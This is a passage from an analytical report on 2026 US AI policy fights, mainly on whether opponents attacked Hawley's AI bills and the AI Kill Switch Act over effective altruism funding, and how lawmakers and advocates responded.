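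Melugin also praised Anthropic, whose founders, investors and employees the Bull Moose Project places in the same network as the EA donors. Anthropic had given about 200 organizations early access to a new model so they could fix weaknesses in their own systems, and she took this as evidence that companies can be responsible without new laws. Attacking EA would have been awkward for that argument. Other critics may not have needed to attack EA, because a conservative who wants to embarrass Hawley can point out that he agrees with Sanders, or with the truck drivers' union, without explaining what effective altruism is.

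The civil-liberties groups, trade associations and think tanks that criticized the GUARD Act focused on age checks, free speech and parents' right to decide. The bill would also have been hard to portray as an effective altruism project, since only one of the 66 names on Hawley's early list of supporters came from the AI safety community.

### The attack on the House kill switch bill

Opponents did use EA funding against another bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government suspend or shut down AI products. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House. *The Manufactured 'Bipartisan' Push For An AI Kill Switch* argues that the five organizations behind the bill only look like a broad coalition. It names Coefficient Giving as a primary funder of three of them: Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Alliance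 for Secure AI and the Future of Life Institute. The other two are ControlAI and the AI Policy Network.

Three of those five groups also had public connections to Hawley's bills. Americans for Responsible Innovation had praised the frontier bill, the AI Policy Network had lobbied on it, and the Alliance for Secure AI had endorsed the GUARD Act. A critic could have made nearly the same argument about the senators' bills by changing a few names. Having a Republican cosponsor, such as Moran, did not protect a bill from this argument.

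Conservative influencers have also campaigned against the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would keep advanced AI chips out of China. In January 2026, more than a dozen of them, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, posted suspiciously similar criticisms of the bill, according to *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026). The Washington Examiner notes that many effective altruists support restrictions on chip exports. There seems to have been no comparable campaign against the frontier bill.

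### The reasons lawmakers gave

No senator seems to have publicly given EA ties as a reason for opposing either bill. House Republicans discussing AI regulation in general with reporters in September 2026 did not mention them either. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) reports that Troy Downing of Montana saw "a false sense of urgency," Brad Knott of North Carolina was suspicious of big businesses that wanted government to suppress their competitors, and Ralph Norman of South Carolina thought the subject too complex for Congress to act on that year. Solender reported that Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation."

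Some of these Republicans did question the motives behind the warnings, but they suspected the companies. Downing said executives "crying gloom and doom" could stop the work in their own companies, so "there's something else going on there." Sacks had made a similar accusation, that Anthropic was using regulation to its own advantage. A lawmaker can hold that suspicion without knowing or caring about Moskovitz. It also does less damage to Hawley, who is at least as suspicious of the companies.

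Trump's posts calling AI doom a "hoax" did not persuade all Republicans. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Jay Obernolte, who has his own AI bill, said he thought the president was objecting to excessive regulation and that he agreed, but he kept asking Congress to act quickly.

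### How much the silence proves

A lack of public attacks does not show that opponents avoided the subject in private, because a lobbyist who told a senator's aide that EA donors were behind the frontier bill would leave no public record. The Bull Moose Project created opportunities for such conversations by offering policymakers private briefings on its findings, but Buzzetti's announcement does not say who accepted.

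The absence of attacks over effective altruism ties is weaker evidence that the label is harmless if opponents were unlikely to attack anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that opponents had a 60% chance of using the label against the frontier bill if it was a real weakness and a 20% chance if it was not. Someone who began with a 50% estimate that the label is a weakness would lower it to 40 / (40 + 80), or about 33%, after seeing no attack. But if opponents thought the bill was unlikely to pass, the chances of an attack might have been only 10% and 5%, and the estimate would fall only to 90 / (90 + 95), or about 49%.

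The second pair of numbers is probably more realistic for most of the bill's history. Reason said from the start that the bill was unlikely to pass as written, and few people bother to use a strong attack against a bill that a committee chair is already ignoring. That changed in September 2026, when Hawley and Blumenthal demanded a vote and the Pentagon denounced effective altruism within about a week of each other. An opponent who thought the label would hurt the bill then had good reason to connect the bill to effective altruism, but apparently nobody did so in public.

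Opponents may have held back because Hawley sponsored the bill. The Bull Moose Project addresses populist conservatives, many of whom presumably like him, and attacking him could have driven readers away. The Pentagon's slogan would also have been hard to use against a senator who had told conservatives a year earlier that Americanism and transhumanism could not coexist. If this is why opponents held back, his sponsorship protected the bill from the label, in line with the hidden-cost reading. But there is no direct evidence that anyone considered such an attack and decided against it.

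### How advocates replied

EA-linked advocates mostly answered the attacks on their money by defending the cause. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed "unprecedented risks." Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, said that wealthy people's agreement that AI is dangerous "isn't an argument against it," and added that even AI developers see a few percent chance that it could cause human extinction. He is right that a donor's motives cannot make a warning false. But senators have other reasons to ask who is paying, such as to learn whether a group's Republican lobbyist speaks for any Republicans.

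Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has also argued that AI safety is underfunded. It compares the field with climate change mitigation, which received roughly $9 billion to $15 billion in philanthropic funding in 2023. That is many times Weiss-Blatt's total for AI, which covers several years. The movement looks small beside other causes, but it may not be small beside other AI policy lobbies, which is the comparison that matters in Washington.

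ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, was open about paying for publicity. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was a "massive awareness gap with the public" and that people now get much of their information from online creators.

When Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, asked Leamer to comment for *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, he replied that EA organizations had funded or employed its staff and wanted to undermine a bipartisan federal framework for AI. Transformer printed his statement with a link to a full list of its own donors. It asked Leamer for the donors to three organizations, including Build American AI, and he did not provide them. Publishing a donor list is a good answer to the charge of secrecy, but it also makes the donors easier for other critics to find.
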